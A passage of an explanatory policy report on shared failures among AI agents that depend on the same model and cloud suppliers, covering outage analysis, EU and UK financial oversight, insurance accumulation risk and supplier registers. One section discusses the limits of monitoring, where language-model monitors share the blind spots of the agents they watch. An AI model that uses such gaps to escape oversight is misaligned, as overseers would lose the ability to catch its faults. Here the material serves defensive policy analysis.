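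Anthropic could have sorted its failed requests by location to test whether the Memphis site was at fault. Suppose it normally handled a third of its requests in Memphis. If the fault was unrelated to location, about a third of the failures would have occurred there, but if the Memphis site had failed, nearly all of them would have. Even ten randomly chosen failures would have distinguished these cases, because the chance of all ten coming from Memphis by luck is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

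A faulty software update that Anthropic had installed only in Memphis would have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, the monitor would have needed SpaceXAI's log of when its equipment failed, timed by the same clock as Anthropic's records. The start times on the two status pages were only seven minutes apart, so a small error in either could have reversed their order. With all these records, the monitor could probably have determined within hours whether Claude and Grok had failed from the same cause.

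ChatGPT's failure would have taken longer to explain. Traffic records with shared timestamps could have ruled out displaced users as the cause, but confirming that they were the cause would also have required OpenAI's engineers to explain the routing error. Supplier records could not have shown how many companies' agents stopped working, or what that cost the companies.

The monitor probably wouldn't have shortened the Claude outage, since Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause 18 minutes after the errors began. The monitor would mainly have helped Anthropic's customers. A retailer that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup could have learned months earlier that both depended on Memphis, and chosen a different backup.

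### What regulators already collect

European finance has the closest thing to such a register. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU financial supervisors use firms' registers of technology contracts to identify critical suppliers. They assess whether a supplier supports essential functions, how much the financial system depends on it and how easily firms could replace it. The supplier can respond before the supervisors decide.

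In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical technology providers for the finance industry, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there is no timetable.

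DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The 3,383 reports for 2025 amount to about 0.18 per firm, and about a third of the incidents had effects in more than one country. *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), a summary by Spain's securities regulator, CNMV, links almost a third of the incidents to outside suppliers or other third parties. It also notes that reporting practices differ between countries and sectors, so a country with more reports may not have had more failures. These figures cover financial technology in general, not just AI agents.

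The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the first four, designated from 13 July 2026, as the local subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. They must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, Tech Monitor reports. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list includes no company that specialises in AI models.

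The UK regime covers only the services these companies supply to finance, and DORA was written for financial firms. Neither would put the furniture retailer or the food wholesaler on a register, even if their agents ran in the same data centre as a bank's. The retailer and wholesaler could still benefit if the supplier made its whole service more reliable to satisfy the regulators.

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and has two duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, must report them to national authorities. The second duty was due to start in August 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes how the EU has since revised the Act's timetable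 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The Act's definition of a serious incident would exclude many failures that matter for hidden coupling. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A fault that made thousands of agents slightly less accurate for three weeks would probably not qualify unless it led to one of these harms.

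Outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. Such accounts can help other developers, but a monitor cannot use them to compare failure rates, because one company may publish far more of its failures than another.

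### Proposals for wider monitoring

Official bodies have begun to treat shared AI suppliers as a distinct risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites a December 2025 report by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The report warns that institutions with similar models could behave more alike and become harder to supervise. In November 2026 the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This would help each bank understand its own suppliers, but someone would still have to combine the banks' maps to find the links between banks.

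The Gradient Institute's 2026 report for the Australian government sets out who could act in different settings. An organisation can inspect all the agents it runs. Organisations that share a platform can agree on rules, which could include disclosing their models and reporting incidents. On the open internet, no central authority can require disclosure or reporting. Reid and colleagues describe these gaps for policymakers but deliberately make no policy recommendations.

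Reed and colleagues propose changing the law so that regulators also oversee the companies that develop and adapt AI systems, because the businesses that use these systems lack the knowledge to manage all the risks. Each company's responsibility would depend on what it contributed, knew and could control. Microsoft, which would be one of the companies overseen, funded the research, though the authors take responsibility for their views.

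Insurers have a direct financial reason to look for hidden coupling, because they may have to pay many clients at once. They call this accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of making a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. But if 400 clients use the same model provider and a fault there causes a fifth of them to claim, the insurer owes $80 million from one event. To identify this risk in advance, the insurer has to record each client's suppliers and add up the possible claims linked to each supplier.

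Many insurers don't know how much AI risk they have taken on. Trout and colleagues explain that most of it falls under existing cyber and liability policies that were not priced for AI agents. They want insurers to track this exposure across all their policies, partly by working with model providers to measure clients' use of AI. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, would model large shared losses, and the Council of Lloyd's would do so for the whole Lloyd's insurance market. The lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and could benefit if the market for it grows.

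They also suggest that insurers should exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, because they can't yet insure them safely. This exclusion would protect the insurer but leave its clients with the loss. It could also weaken the insurer's incentive to find out which clients share a provider.

Proposals for collecting incident data include a shared database for insurers, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The last two would complement each other, because mandatory disclosure can cover events too large to hide, while anonymous reports may bring in near misses that companies would otherwise not report.

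### Secrecy, privacy and security

Suppliers may object that a register would expose trade secrets, such as where they rent computing capacity and how much they use. Confidential reporting can reduce this problem. The EU supervisors must publish their annual overviews of incidents in anonymous, aggregated form, according to Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*. But the retailer can't learn from aggregated figures whether its two providers share a building. A register could answer that question with a yes or no without revealing the address, though it would have to limit such queries so that nobody could reconstruct the whole map.

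Privacy is easier to protect, because most of these measures do not require customers' conversations. Test inputs contain no customer data, and alerts can use daily counts. Companies can also hide their individual counts from the monitor. For example, two firms can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The monitor can then calculate the correct total without learning either count. But it can't tell which firm has the problem, and it would need more detailed records to investigate an alert.

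Competition law is a more serious obstacle when rivals exchange information directly. If model providers told one another about their spare capacity or planned changes, they could use the information to coordinate prices or limit supply. An independent body could instead collect the data and return only what each company needed for safety. Trout and colleagues suggest CyberAcuView, which pools data on cyber incidents for insurers, as a model. How much this arrangement lowers the legal risk would depend on the country and on what the companies shared.

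A complete register would also help attackers by showing which supplier they could breach to reach the most firms. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared model can attract attacks because the possible gain grows with the number of firms using it, while the effort required may stay the same. Attackers can already identify the largest suppliers from public lists and market surveys, but a register would reveal less obvious links, such as a small connector that hundreds of firms use. Its operator should therefore keep these links confidential and avoid storing passwords or access tokens with them.

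How much work a register creates depends largely on who does the reporting. If 1,000 firms each ask the same ten suppliers the same questions, the suppliers have to answer 10,000 times in total, whereas a register would need only one filing from each supplier. Firms would still have to report which suppliers they use and keep that list up to date, which would be a larger burden for a small wholesaler than for a bank that already does it under DORA.

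### False alarms and blind spots

People will soon ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks for a shared fault every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks, or about nine times a year. If there are four real faults a year and it detects 90 per cent of them, only about 29 per cent of its alarms will be real.

Waiting for a second hour of abnormal figures would remove most false alarms caused by random variation, but fewer of those caused by a busy sales day. It would also delay every real warning. The monitor could instead request more data when the signal is weak, and advise firms to switch providers only when it is strong. A false alarm that made thousands of agents switch at once could overload the fallback provider.

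Monitors can also share the faults of the systems they watch. A language model that checks agents' messages for signs of trouble may miss the same problems the agents miss, especially if they run on the same model. Adding more monitors does not help with problems that all of them miss, and Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar limit on detection in their formal model. But much of the monitoring doesn't need a language model. Ordinary software can count errors, compare timestamps and search a supplier register.

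The monitor also has to keep running when shared infrastructure fails, which Downdetector could not do during Cloudflare's outage in November 2025. It should not run in a single cloud or rely on the same network services as the companies it covers.

Nagaraj and Lee raise the more basic objection that monitoring cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. Their proof assumes that a review can't stop the irreversible action in time, so the conclusion follows quite directly. This is realistic for some failures. The intruder who used Drift's stolen tokens copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, and no later alert could undo that. The assumption is much less realistic for a fault like Claude's routing bug, which lasted 30 days.

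Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the way to reduce the remaining risk is to limit dependence on any single model in advance. This is an argument against relying on alerts but not against keeping a register, because a regulator or firm would have to find shared dependence before it could limit it.

### Who could act on an alert

The organisations best placed to detect a shared fault often cannot fix it. The table shows what each could do after an alert.

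| Organisation | Possible action | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model or cloud provider | Reverse an update, move traffic or cancel stolen tokens | Sees little of what its customers' agents do |
| Firm using an agent | Pause the agent, switch provider or have staff check its work | Cannot repair the shared part |
| EU financial supervisors | Request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations to designated suppliers | No specialist AI developers designated so far |
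| UK financial regulators | Gather information, and make and enforce rules for designated suppliers | Only services supplied to finance |
| Insurer | Require tests, raise prices or exclude a risk | Acts mainly when it writes or renews a policy |

Only the first two could normally act within minutes. The financial regulators' powers are better suited to making a supplier fix a weakness over several months. Business Quarter reports that the supervisors can also impose fines under DORA in some circumstances. But Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers under both regimes.

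Governments can act much faster when they have the legal power and are willing to use it, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But such an order can disrupt every agent that uses the model. A regulator with emergency powers would need a register showing which firms would lose service, and agreed conditions for using those powers.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these schemes prevents joint failures among AI agents. The first DORA incident report provides a baseline for later years, and the UK regulators began their oversight only in July 2026. Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026, when the company had been on the EU's list for almost a year, but nobody knows how many other outages the oversight may have prevented. Researchers could measure the effect of oversight by comparing the frequency and length of designated suppliers' outages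 before and after designation, using similar suppliers outside the regime as a control.

Pooled incident data has helped in other fields. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used medical malpractice claims to develop better practices and, they say, helped reduce deaths sharply. Doctors could learn from old claims because the human body had not changed. But a provider may replace an AI model before an insurer settles the first claim about it, so a similar project for AI agents would have to collect and share its findings much faster.
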